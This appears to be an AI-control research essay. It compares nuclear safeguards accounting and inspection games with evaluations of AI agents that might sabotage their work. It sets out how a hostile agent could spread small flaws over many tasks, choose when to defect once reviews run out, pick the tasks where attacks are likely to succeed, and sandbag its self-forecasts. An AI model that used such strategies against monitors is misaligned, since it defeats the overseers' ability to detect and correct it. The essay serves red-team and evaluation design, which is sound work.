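On the nine chosen patterns, the change-sensitive test performs almost as well as an inspector could by knowing the pattern in advance. But if the thief spreads the same 50 kg over all 60 periods instead of 40, the test detects the theft about as often as it raises a false alarm when nothing is stolen.

A constant loss looks exactly like a constant measurement error. The change-sensitive test takes its baseline from the plant's own record, which already includes the theft if it began on the first day. In one of the nine patterns, the loss starts in the first period and stops after the 40th. The test gives no useful signal during the theft and raises the alarm only afterwards, because the balances shift when the thief stops.

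I would put more weight on this result than on any other in the study because it shows how a red team could overrate a test. Evaluators who had tried only the nine patterns would have recommended the change-sensitive test and reported that it caught at least 94% of attacks. Their attackers were all competent and the patterns were all reasonable, but they would not have tried an attacker who never varies.

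Avenhaus and colleagues conclude that no single test is best against every pattern. They recommend a pair, one based on cumulative sums and one sensitive to change, with the false alarm rate divided between them. Running every available test at once would produce too many false alarms. The pair covers most of the patterns they studied, but not the constant loss of 50 kg, which even the theoretically best test detects only 9.3% of the time. To detect that loss more often, the plant has to reduce the shared error. By the guaranteed-detection formula, recalibrating after every period would raise the detection rate to about 78%. The change-sensitive test also requires exact knowledge of how the errors are related, and they leave open how well it would work if that knowledge were slightly wrong.

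### How far real inspectors met their goals

The IAEA's advisers recommended a 90% to 95% chance of detecting the loss of one significant quantity, with a false alarm rate below 5%. In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked out what this would mean for the plant Japan was planning at Rokkasho, which was to process 800 tonnes of fuel a year. With a measurement uncertainty of 1% and one physical inventory a year, inspectors would have a 95% chance of detecting a loss only if it reached 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities (Lyman, 2005, *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*).

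Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, quote a similar calculation by Shirley Johnson, who had led the IAEA's safeguards project at the Rokkasho plant. The plant's annual throughput contains about 8,000 kg of plutonium, so an uncertainty of 1% is 80 kg. If 80 kg is the standard deviation, the formula implies that a loss of 8 kg has about a 6% chance of being detected, compared with a false alarm rate of 5%.

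Lyman argues that after the September 2001 attacks, inspectors should accept more false alarms in return for better detection. At this plant that would be a bad trade, because raising the false alarm rate to 20% would raise the chance of detecting 8 kg to only about 23%. Kuperman and colleagues add that frequent false alarms may lead operators to ignore the system or switch it off.

For a time the IAEA used a more modest target. *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1995) gives it as 8 kg or 3.3% of a plant's annual throughput, whichever was larger. For Rokkasho, 3.3% would be about 264 kg. The IAEA had dropped the target by 1991. Some people saw this as a move towards stricter standards, and Lyman suspects it also hid an embarrassing number.

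Nobody can say what a given test guarantees without knowing Σ, and inspectors often lacked good data on measurement error. The Office of Technology Assessment found these data so incomplete or poor that inspectors rarely had firm grounds to challenge an operator. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) describes the same problem at the older Japanese plant at Tokai.

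Several plants had large discrepancies in their plutonium accounts. At a fuel factory in Tokai, 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for by 1994. The operator attributed this to powder stuck in the equipment, but could measure the powder in place only to within about 15%, or 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out that 8 kg had gone elsewhere. Reducing the discrepancy to below 10 kg required a shutdown and $100 million of work. At the British plant Thorp, a broken pipe leaked solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium, and eight months passed before the accounts showed that something was wrong. Four years earlier, the operator and the European inspectors had described the plant's near-real-time accounting as fully operational.

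Kuperman and colleagues do not show that anyone stole plutonium in these cases. The loss at Thorp was a leak, and the operators attributed most of the others to residue, waste or poor estimates. But a system that takes eight months to detect an accidental loss of 190 kg would be unlikely to detect the theft of 8 kg.

The people who built the safeguards at Rokkasho supplemented the material accounts with other measures. Ehinger and Johnson describe monitoring of the solution in the tanks, checks of the pipework against the plant's design, and independent sampling. Inspectors can use these measures to detect the removal itself rather than the resulting shortfall in the accounts. As the Office of Technology Assessment notes, a thief has to get the material out by some physical route, and inspectors who know the plant's design can watch the routes. More frequent accounting also helps. *Near Real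 Time Accountancy at JNC-1* (2014) reports that inspectors added it at a Japanese site with four large plants because standard accounting would not give high confidence of timely detection.

The historical record suggests that inspectors do better than the formula predicts. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failure of the strongest verification systems. An earlier IAEA system failed repeatedly, but it missed secret facilities rather than slow diversion from declared ones. Layered safeguards may have deterred diversion, or states with secret facilities may not have needed it. The record also can't include diversion that nobody noticed, so it is weak evidence about the pattern that is worst in theory.

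### Where the comparison with plutonium fails

Plutonium that enters a plant must come out, stay inside or decay, so if none is diverted, MUF is zero apart from measurement error. No such physical law determines how many faults an honest agent would leave in 1,000 tasks, or how much progress a research project should have made by June. The company has to estimate the honest figure, and any error in that estimate applies to every task. If it bases the estimate on the agent's own past work, it has the same problem as the change-sensitive test, because that record may include sabotage from the beginning.

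Avenhaus and colleagues also assume that the operator does not falsify the data, and they stress that real inspectors must verify this separately. But an AI agent may write the logs and test reports from which the company calculates its total. The thief in their model also cannot influence the measurement errors, while an agent might be able to tell which tasks the monitor judges badly.

The most fundamental difference is in how harm adds up. Every gram taken from the plant counts the same, whether 8 kg leaves in one container or in 40, which is why the overall balance is such a good test. Harm from software or research may depend on how flaws combine. Two flaws may each be harmless alone but serious together, and ten faults in a program that nobody uses may do no damage.

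Suppose harm comes only from pairs of flaws, and each pair does one unit of harm. Ten flaws make 45 pairs and do 45 units of harm, just short of the company's threshold of 50. An eleventh flaw raises the harm to 55 units. A reviewer who counts flaws sees a 10% increase, while the harm has grown by 22% and crossed the threshold. Because the harm depends on which actions end up together, spreading them as evenly as possible is no longer the best attack. A red team that scores each action separately and adds up the scores would report 11 small flaws, so it has to measure the harm done by the whole set.

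## Choosing when to defect

An agent that has behaved well for months can still choose when to defect, that is, when to stop behaving well. If a red team sets that moment arbitrarily, for example at the first task, the blue team may catch the attack easily. Game theorists have studied this choice since the early 1960s, when the concern was that a state might sign an arms treaty and then consider breaking it.

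### The inspection game

*Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) describes the simplest version, in which one player decides whether to break a rule and an inspector simultaneously decides whether to inspect. The first player gains 2 from a violation if there is no inspection, loses 1 if there is one, and gets 0 for complying. The inspector gains 1 for catching a violation, loses 2 for missing one, and loses 1 for inspecting someone who complied. If the inspector never inspected, the other player would always violate, and if it always inspected, the other player would always comply and the inspections would be wasted. Both therefore choose at random. The inspector inspects two times in three, which makes the average gain from violating zero, and the other player violates one time in four, which makes inspecting and not inspecting equally good for the inspector.

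Each player's probability depends on the other's payoffs. If the penalty doubles from 1 to 2, the inspector can cut inspections to half the time, but the violator still violates one time in four. Kolokoltsov and colleagues credit this result to George Tsebelis, who argued that heavier penalties change how often the authorities enforce a law but not how often people break it.

Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, added time to the inspection problem. His inspector may examine a fixed number of events in a longer series, such as tremors that might be secret nuclear tests, and the violator can count the inspections as they happen. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, extended the model to a violator that plans several violations with different rewards. His game has n periods, m inspections and k violations still intended. An inspection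 that coincides with a violation always catches it and ends the game. Otherwise play moves to the next period.

Each period is then a small, separate game. The entries below are the inspector's payoffs, and the violator's are the same numbers with the sign reversed.

| | Violator complies | Violator violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | v(n−1, m−1, k) | b × r |
| Inspector does not inspect | v(n−1, m, k) | v(n−1, m, k−1) − r |

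Here v is the value of a game, meaning the inspector's expected payoff when both sides play as well as possible. The reward for the next violation is r, and b is the penalty factor, so a violator that is caught loses b times r. When b = 0, a catch ends the game without a penalty.

Three of the four entries refer to a shorter game, so the whole can be solved backwards from the end. If as many inspections as periods remain, the violator complies throughout and the value is zero. If no inspections remain, it collects every reward it still has time for. Von Stengel found an explicit solution:

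v(n, m, k) = −t(n, m, k) / s(n, m)

s(n, m) = the sum of C(n, i) × b^(m−i), for i from 0 to m

t(n, m, k) = the sum of rᵢ × C(n−i, m), for i from 1 to k

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n, and rᵢ is the reward for the i-th violation. In the first period the inspector inspects with probability s(n−1, m−1)/s(n, m). This expression contains neither k nor the rewards, so an inspector can follow the rule without knowing whether earlier violations have succeeded. Von Stengel also proved that the rule has this property only if the penalty is proportional to the reward at stake.

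In a game with 10 periods, 3 inspections, one intended violation, a reward of 1 and b = 1, t = C(9, 3) = 84 and s = 1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176, so the value is −84/176, or about −0.48. The inspector inspects in the first period with probability 46/176, or about 0.26. A violation in that period succeeds with probability of about 0.74, so it is worth about 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48 to the violator, the same as waiting.

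The violator violates with the probability q that makes the inspector indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting. If the violator complies, inspecting leaves the inspector with a game worth −0.609 (nine periods and two inspections left) instead of −0.431 (nine periods and three inspections left), a loss of 0.178. If the violator violates, inspecting raises the inspector's payoff from −1 to +1, a gain of 2. The expected loss equals the expected gain when 0.178 × (1 − q) = 2q, so q = 0.178/2.178, or about 0.08.

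### Why a good attacker mostly waits

The violator lets the first period pass 92% of the time, largely because it can act at most once in ten periods and so must let most of them pass. If it could not see the inspections, its best plan would be to pick one of the ten periods at random. It would then let the first period pass 90% of the time and gain 0.40 on average.

If the violator can watch the inspections, that gain rises from 0.40 to 0.48. Each inspection of an honest period leaves fewer for the remaining periods, and after the third inspection the violator can act without risk. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) covers the smallest case, with two periods and one inspection. There, seeing the inspection raises the violator's payoff from zero to 1/3 when reward and penalty are equal.

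But the violator sometimes has to strike early, to make it risky for the inspector to save inspections. If it always waited for the inspections to run out, the inspector would save all three for the last three periods, and they would never run out in time for the violator to act safely. Over the ten-period game at these odds, the violator succeeds about 66% of the time, is caught about 18% of the time, and never acts in the remaining games.

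A violator that plans more violations acts sooner. For seven violations, each worth 1, the same formulas give an expected gain of 210/176, about 1.19, and the probability of acting in the first period rises to 0.22, from 0.08 for a single violation. The expected gain is only two and a half times that of a single violation because the game ends the first time the violator is caught. Waiting therefore matters most for concentrated attacks. An agent that divides its harm over 50 tasks has to start early enough to fit them in, and a test is more likely to include some of them.

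### When the inspector can commit

So far the inspector has made a new decision in each period. It could instead announce its inspection probabilities in advance and follow a random device that the violator can verify. Michael Maschler first analysed this arrangement for Dresher's game, and von Stengel extended it to several violations. They also changed the payoffs so that catching a violation is a loss for the inspector, though a smaller one than missing it, because the treaty has still failed to prevent the violation.

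The inspector announces the same probabilities as before, but the violator now complies while any inspections remain and violates as soon as none do. The violator is indifferent between complying and violating at those probabilities, so the inspector could make complying strictly better by raising them slightly.

In the ten-period game, suppose the inspector loses half as much from catching a violation as from missing one. Without commitment, von Stengel's formulas imply that the violator succeeds in 72% of games and is caught in 24%. With commitment, the violator waits until no inspections remain, so it is never caught. It succeeds in the 48% of games in which the inspections run out before the last period. The inspector's expected loss falls from 0.84 to 0.48, while the violator's expected gain does not change.

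Keeping such a promise is difficult. In the model of *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024), people offend only if they expect the monitoring rate to be below some threshold, so an inspector could deter every offence by committing to a rate slightly above it. But according to the paper, regulators often lack the formal power to commit. When everybody complies, further inspections look like a waste of money, and a manager under pressure will be tempted to skip them. A company could make its promise more credible by having software draw the tasks for review and fixing the reviewers' budget for the year.

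Committing to the odds of an inspection is very different from publishing a timetable of inspections. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) reports a field experiment on the illegal sale of hake, a fish, in markets. Where inspectors came often and on a predictable schedule, vendors hid their fish about 3.5 times as often as under any other combination of frequency and schedule. The vendors had learned from the frequent visits when to hide it.

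Even a credible chance of review may be too low to deter violations. If every task has the same independent chance p of review, and review always reveals harm, a violator gains on average whenever p is below 1/(1 + b), where b is the penalty divided by the reward. A company that reviews 5% of its agent's tasks would therefore need a penalty more than 19 times the reward. For an AI agent the penalty is presumably retraining or shutdown, and nobody knows how a hostile model would weigh that against the harm it wants to do. False alarms complicate deterrence further. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) conclude that announced inspection procedures lead to legal behaviour under reasonable assumptions even when false alarms are possible, but Avenhaus and Krieger give a case in which announcing them does not deter.

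An agent that complies while inspections remain and defects as soon as they run out will have a perfect record in any test that stops before the last inspection. A blue team can prevent inspections from running out by keeping some chance of review on every task, no matter how many it has already reviewed. Evaluators should also continue their tests past the end of the planned reviews.

### Rare defection and the size of a test

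Suppose an agent plans a single harmful act somewhere in 1,000 tasks and can't see which tasks the reviewers read. Its best plan is to defect on each task with probability 1 in 1,000. In 300 independent runs of one task each, the probability that it never defects is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives a rule for surgeons who have reported series of operations without complications. If an event has not occurred in n cases, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. This "rule of three" comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p, the rate at which n cases would pass without an event only 5% of the time.

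By that rule, 300 clean runs are compatible with a defection rate of up to 1%, ten times the example's rate of 1 in 1,000. At 1%, a model would defect about ten times in a month of 1,000 tasks. Even at 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one defection in the month is 63%, and one may be enough for a concentrated attack.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to published sets of prompts that test whether models produce harmful answers. If the true rate of harmful answers is 1 in 1,000, a set of 313 prompts produces none 73% of the time. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, but the largest of the eight sets reviewed has 2,100. At a true rate of 1 in 100, 299 prompts are enough. Tests of this size can therefore rule out common misbehaviour but provide little evidence about an attacker that rarely defects.

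Trials are harder to count with agents, since a run may take hours and it isn't always clear what counts as one trial. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares some of the zero or near-zero results that developers have published. One from OpenAI came from repeated runs of a single task, while Anthropic counted tasks and gave the model up to 30 attempts at each. The rule of three can't be applied directly to either number, because it requires independent trials under deployment conditions. Three hundred runs of one task are mostly evidence about that task. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) derives statistical guarantees from clean records of multi-step agents, but warns that these guarantees depend on modelling assumptions that audits do not test, and can change substantially when those assumptions change.

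Evaluators can learn more from each test case by repeating it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that a given query produces a bad output, even when a single try looks harmless. They found that the highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, so evaluators can use a small test to forecast the risk in a large deployment. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method works well for behaviour that is rare by chance, but it assumes that the test queries and the deployment queries come from the same distribution. If an agent is waiting for something that never occurs in the test, its probability of defecting is zero in every test run, so there is no trend to extrapolate.

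### Free timing and forced attacks

Evaluators can test a patient attacker by giving the red-team model a long series of tasks, telling it to do harm without getting caught, and letting it choose which tasks to sabotage. They can then observe the whole attack policy, including how well the model chooses when to act.

Letting a model choose when to attack can require many runs. A model that attacks once in 1,000 runs needs about 300,000 runs to produce 300 attacks. Low total damage may also mean that the model attacked too rarely or at the wrong times, rather than that the safeguards are good. If bad timing was the reason, a later model that is no better at causing harm but better at choosing when to attack could do much more damage against the same safeguards.

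Alternatively, the evaluators can make the model attack every time and measure how often the safeguards catch it. They leave the rate of attack as an unknown and set it to whatever value is worst for the company. Suppose the forced attacks show a 2% chance of detection, each successful attack does one unit of harm, and the company removes the agent at the first detection. With a chance of detection c and an attack rate x, the expected harm over 1,000 tasks is

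((1 − c)/c) × (1 − (1 − xc)¹⁰⁰⁰)

| Attack rate | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0 unit |
| 1% | 8.9 units |
| 10% | 42 units |
| 100% | 49 units |

The expected harm stays below 49 units whatever attack rate the real agent would choose, so evaluators don't need to know that rate. Every test run also includes an attack. In Redwood Research's terms, the forced attacker is a bounding adversary for timing.

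However, the worst rate has to be used to estimate the probability of serious damage, rather than the average damage. If a company suffers serious damage at 50 units, an agent that attacks in every task has a 36% chance of reaching that threshold before its first detection, even though the average is only 49 units.

The calculation also assumes that the chance of detection is the same at every attack rate, which is often false. An agent that attacks constantly may leave an obvious pattern. Suppose the safeguards catch 10% of its attacks when it attacks in every task, but only 2% when it attacks in one task out of ten. Evaluators who tested only constant attacks would report a limit of 9 units, but an agent attacking at the lower rate would do 42. Evaluators should therefore measure detection at several rates and mix the attacks with honest runs. Mixing also prevents reviewers from knowing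 that every task is harmful, which would make them more suspicious than usual.

A forced test also averages over good and bad moments to attack, while a capable attacker may be able to tell which are safe. Suppose a model is free to choose when to attack, does so in a tenth of its tasks, and the safeguards catch only 0.5% of those attacks. By the same formula, it does about 78 units of harm, well above the supposed worst case of 49. Evaluators can only discover this by letting some models choose when to attack. I would use forced attacks for most of the runs, because it takes far fewer runs to collect each one, and a smaller free-timing test to check whether the model picks easier moments than average. The free-timing test still needs several hundred attacks to measure a detection rate as low as 0.5%.

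Pessimistic assumptions can overstate risk here too. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) recommends using all available information instead of cautious upper limits. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that pessimism compounds when analysts combine several rule-of-three limits. A company would do this if it multiplied an upper limit on missed attacks by an upper limit on damage. Reporting the harm at several attack rates, as in the table, keeps the worst case and shows how much of that harm comes from the assumption about timing.

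### When waiting stops paying

The violator in Dresher's game knows how many inspections remain, but an AI agent often won't. If the company hides which tasks its reviewers read, the agent also loses the advantage of observing the reviews. It may still learn something about them from comments on its work, so hiding the reviews properly could mean delaying or withholding useful feedback.

The assumption that the agent is patient is stronger. Suppose that before each new period there is a 10% chance that the company replaces the agent with a newer model. In the ten-period game, acting in the first period is still worth 0.48 against the original inspector, but waiting is now worth at most 0.43, so the agent should act at once. An inspector who foresaw this would use more inspections early. Evaluators should also not assume that the dangerous part of a deployment comes at the end.

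An agent can also have reasons to wait that von Stengel's model leaves out. Rewards in the model depend on how many violations have already succeeded, not on the date, so it doesn't account for an agent that holds back because it expects wider access next month. Sabotage of research may favor acting early, because later experiments build on earlier ones and an early error can do more damage.

Inspections in these games never fail, and relaxing this assumption changes the attacker's behaviour abruptly. Avenhaus and Krieger show that if reward and penalty are equal and the checks miss more than half of the violations they examine, even an inspected violation has a positive expected gain. The violator then always acts exactly once and is equally likely to do so in each period. With 10 periods, 3 inspections and a miss rate of 60%, its expected gain is 0.76, compared with 0.48 when inspections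 never fail, and seeing the inspections no longer helps it. A red team facing checks this weak can therefore choose when to attack at random without reducing its expected gain.

The forced-attack calculation depends most on the assumption that the company removes the agent after catching it. Other inspection games, including Harold Kuhn's from the 1960s, let play continue after a detection. A company might do the same unintentionally if a reviewer takes a harmful change for an honest mistake, corrects it and lets the agent continue. At a 2% chance of detection per attack, an agent that attacks in all 1,000 tasks would then do 980 units of harm instead of 49.

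## Choosing which opportunities to use

An agent that can wait for a good moment can also choose which tasks to attack, which is called attack selection. Harmful actions succeed more often on some tasks than on others, so an attacker that can tell these tasks apart does more damage with the same number of actions. An attacker that selects badly is weaker than it could be. Evaluators make a separate choice when they test many attack policies and report the one with the best score. If they choose carelessly among the test results, they make the attacker look stronger than it is.

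### What good judgement is worth

Suppose a harmful action succeeds, meaning that the agent does the harm and nobody notices, with probability 0.9 on half of the tasks and 0.3 on the other half. An agent that picks tasks at random has a success rate of 0.6. If the agent has a judge, meaning any method of telling good opportunities from poor ones, that is right 75% of the time, it can act only on tasks the judge classifies as good. Three quarters of its actions then fall on good opportunities, and its success rate is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. With a perfect judge, it would be 0.9.

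The gap widens if several actions must all succeed, or if the company removes the agent after its first failure. The last column assumes the agent never runs out of tasks.

| How the agent chooses | Success per action | Five successes out of five | Average successes before the first failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 60% | 8% | 1.5 |
| Judge that is right 75% of the time | 75% | 24% | 3 |
| Perfect judge | 90% | 59% | 9 |

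The attacker misses some opportunities by being selective. Over 1,000 tasks, an agent that acts every time succeeds 600 times. With a perfect judge, it acts on 500 tasks and succeeds 450 times, so it gives up 150 successes. With the 75% judge, it also acts on 500 tasks but succeeds only 375 times, so it gives up 225 successes, half of them on good opportunities that the judge wrongly rejected. Machine-learning researchers call this the risk–coverage trade-off, which *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) describes as the amount of coverage a system must give up to reach a target accuracy.

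Selection therefore helps only when the loss from a failure is large enough. An agent that gains r from a success and loses c from a failure should act when its chance of success is above c/(r + c) (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025, *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?*).

If a failure loses as much as a success gains, the threshold is 0.5. Acting on all 1,000 tasks then yields a net gain of 200, which rises to 250 with the 75% judge and 400 with a perfect judge. If a failure loses only a tenth as much as a success gains, the threshold drops to 0.09 and the agent should act on everything. The agent also has less reason to be selective when its judge is unreliable. The tasks that the 75% judge rejects still succeed 45% of the time, so skipping them helps only if a failure loses more than 0.82 times what a success gains. With a perfect judge, that figure drops to 0.43.

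When one failure ends the attack, c includes everything the agent could still have done. With a perfect judge, the agent in this example should pass up every poor opportunity until the last task, when it has no later opportunities to lose.

### Whether models know their own chances

To select opportunities this way, a model has to forecast its own success before it tries. Researchers measure this ability in two ways. Overconfidence is the average forecast minus the actual success rate. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate tasks the model will complete from tasks it will fail. It is usually measured by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. In the invented example, the 75% judge scores 0.66. Even the perfect judge scores only 0.81, because it forecasts each action's exact odds of success,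 but the outcome still depends on chance.

Overconfidence is much easier to fix. Barkan and colleagues offered models imaginary contracts for short programming tasks, with a reward of 1 for success and a penalty of 1 for failure, and adjusted the mix so that each model could do half of them. GPT-4.1 was so overconfident that, if it had acted on its unadjusted forecasts, it would have accepted every contract and earned nothing on average. The researchers then used its actual results to raise the forecast chance of success needed to accept a contract from 0.5 to 0.97. With this threshold, the same forecasts yielded about 0.1 per contract, compared with 0.5 for perfect forecasts. In a simplified model of an attack on safeguards, they estimated that forecasts of this quality roughly doubled many models' chance of success compared with random choice.

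Their later paper, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), covers more models and longer tasks. On 1,140 short programming tasks, every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed to make this distinction better, though most of them still did so less well than several GPT and Llama models. The GPT and Llama families showed no trend with capability.

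The researchers then gave the models nine contracts in a row and reported the result of each accepted contract, so that the models could learn from experience. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more by the ninth contract, mainly because they accepted fewer contracts. Their discrimination barely improved. All the models made roughly rational decisions given their own forecasts, which suggests that their forecasts, rather than their decision-making, limited their earnings.

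Models are worse at forecasting their success on longer tasks. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked three models to forecast their success on 100 substantial software tasks after reading the code but before changing anything. The AUROC was 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro. In the invented example, a judge with an AUROC of 0.64 would be right about 72% of the time, and one with 0.53 about 55%. The sample was small, and the 95% intervals for all three models include chance or come very close to it. On average, Gemini forecast a 99% chance of success, but it succeeded on 22% of the tasks.

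When Kaddour and colleagues showed the models a finished solution, discrimination did not improve. It fell slightly for all three models, but the differences could be due to chance. *Last Step Matters* (2026) similarly reports that an agent's confidence in the middle of a long research task is a poor predictor of the outcome. It was a better predictor in coding tasks, possibly because early changes to files constrain what the agent can do later. An attacker may therefore find it hard to tell partway through whether a long attack is going well.

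Apart from *Last Step Matters*, these studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, but newer models are also overconfident. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) found that GLM-5.2, a strong open model, overestimated its success on command-line tasks by 13 to 15 percentage points, compared with 22 to 41 points for two small models.

Discrimination has improved between some generations of models, but not steadily. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) compared 33 models' stated confidence in their answers to multiple-choice questions. The AUROC rose from 0.71 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.80 for Opus 4.5, then stayed flat for two more versions even though accuracy kept rising. Part of the rise came from better self-knowledge, because Opus 4.5 was less confident about the mistakes it still made. Google's Gemma models gained even more, mostly because later versions stopped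 making mistakes that earlier ones had made confidently.

Knowing when to hold back also seems to be partly separate from general skill. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on situations where they should act and situations where they should hold back. Models that did better at acting tended to do worse at holding back, although the correlation was weak (−0.25). Only Claude Opus 4.7 was more accurate at holding back than at acting.

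All of this concerns ordinary tasks, but an attacker also has to predict how the safeguards will react. A model could judge its own programming well and still have little idea what a reviewer will notice. Barkan and colleagues therefore propose measuring forecasts on tasks from control evaluations.

### Improving the forecasts

A red team can try to improve on the forecasts a model gives when simply asked by training it. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained small models to decide, before answering, whether to solve a question themselves or pass it on. They scored the decisions from 0 to 1, weighting both kinds equally. For a 4-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning raised the score on mathematics from 0.51 to 0.80 and left its problem-solving ability intact. Training the same model to copy the correct decisions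 lowered the score to 0.41 and left only 13% of its original ability. A red team that trains its attacker to select opportunities therefore has to test both the selection and the attacks afterwards.

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small agent to state its confidence at each step of a task, and scored each statement against the final outcome. Across three simulated environments, the AUROC rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. These figures overstate how well the agent predicted failure, because a simple formula based on how far the task had gone and how much the agent had written scored about 0.8 without using the stated confidence. With the effect of those two factors removed, the trained agent scored 0.63–0.81. In live tests, the agent mostly learned to recognise which tasks it would fail, and was less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one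 at the same task. An attacker choosing among tasks mainly needs the first ability.

Some methods need no training. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, gave models a record of their own past results on similar tasks. When agents then withheld the 10% of results they were least sure of, the success rate of the rest rose by up to 8.7 points. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, found that models' ratings of the effort a task required, or of their own ability, often predicted failure better than their stated confidence did. Across 12 models, using the best such rating instead of confidence raised the AUROC by 7 to 10 points on average.

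An attacker that can draft several versions of an action and use only one must be able to recognise a good draft. Suvarna and colleagues had models choose from 32 attempts at each task, all made by one small model. Choosing at random would have picked a successful attempt 42% of the time. GLM-5.2 picked one 65% of the time, and a perfect chooser would have done so 85% of the time.

### How selective to make the test attacker

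A red team that attacks tasks at random will understate what a model with some foresight could do, while assuming perfect foresight gives only a loose upper limit. In the five-action example, the two assumptions give 8% and 59%, a range too wide to support many conclusions. The results for long software tasks suggest a success rate a little below that of the 75% judge, and training might raise it.

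Evaluators should therefore test an attacker that chooses opportunities using the model's own forecasts, improved as far as the budget allows, and report results for random and perfect selection alongside it. They should set the attacker's threshold from practice results, because a real attacker could correct its overconfidence by keeping track of its failures.

The figure for perfect selection is also useful because it doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. A sandbagging model could deliberately give poor forecasts, leading evaluators to conclude that it can't select opportunities well.

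To estimate perfect selection, evaluators can force the model to attack each task several times and see where it tends to succeed. They must then measure the success rate on new attempts, because counting the attempts used to pick the tasks would inflate it. If they forced one attack on each task in the example and kept the tasks where it succeeded, the success rate on those attempts would be 100% by construction. A second round of attacks on the same tasks would succeed only 75% of the time, because some of the first successes were lucky. Keeping only tasks where all three forced attacks succeeded would give about 88% on the next attempt, close to the true limit of 90%.

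### When evaluators pick the best policy

The same mistake can occur when evaluators choose among whole policies. Suppose a red team tests 20 candidate policies on 20 tasks each, and every policy has a true success rate of 50%. Some will score 40% by chance and others 60%, and on average the best of the 20 will score about 71% if the tests are independent. If the red team reports that score as the best policy's success rate, it will overstate the true rate by about 21 percentage points.

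Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) describes it for machine-learning models, where the observed score of the model that tests best is biased upwards. The bias depends on how many candidates there are and how noisy each test is. With 200 tasks per policy instead of 20, the best score would average about 57%. If the policies all run on the same tasks and tend to fail on the same ones, their scores rise and fall together and the bias is smaller.

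Calculations based on the winning score can magnify the error. If an attack needs five successes in a row, a success rate of 71% implies an 18% chance of completing it, while the true rate of 50% implies 3%.

A red team might try to save money by training a statistical model to predict which policies will work, then choosing the policy with the highest prediction, but this can give worse results. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an example in which a simple predictive model is accurate on typical cases, but the option it ranks highest is worthless. Searching for the highest prediction leads to unusual cases, where the model is most likely to be wrong. The red team can find out that the prediction is wrong only by running the chosen policy.

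### Reporting on fresh tasks

Red teams can fix this by choosing the policy on one set of tasks and measuring it on another. In the example, the winner would score 50% on average on the new tasks, because its earlier luck would not carry over. Red teams should still try many policies and keep the strongest, but they should discard the score they used to choose it. Control evaluations in which the red team cannot see the specific test tasks already have this second set.

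That set can be used only once, because if the red team sees the new score, adjusts the policy and tries again on the same tasks, those tasks become part of the search. The set also has to be large enough, since a score from 20 tasks has a standard error of about 11 points, and one from 100 tasks about 5. When each run takes hours, evaluators may not be able to spare that many tasks. Zrnic and Fithian offer a statistical correction that produces valid error margins for the winning candidate from the original data, even when the candidates' results are related.

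For image classifiers, Athalye and colleagues recommend scoring each test case by the attack that works best on it. This is riskier with agents, because agents' results vary from run to run. If 20 policies each succeed half the time by luck, the chance that all of them fail on a given task is about one in a million, so the combined score would be about 100%.

The winner's curse makes the attacker look too strong because evaluators keep the high scores, which contain more good luck than bad. Safeguards that pass against an inflated score would also pass against the corrected one, but the developer may add protection it doesn't need or reject safeguards that were good enough.

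Noisy tests can also lead a red team to discard its best attacker and underestimate the risk. Suppose one of the 20 policies succeeds 70% of the time and the other 19 succeed 50% of the time. If each is tested on 20 tasks, the better policy gets the highest score outright in only about 42% of searches. If the red team picks one of the others, an accurate measurement on fresh tasks will give a success rate of 50% instead of 70%. Retesting the top few candidates before the final measurement makes the red team less likely to pick the wrong policy.

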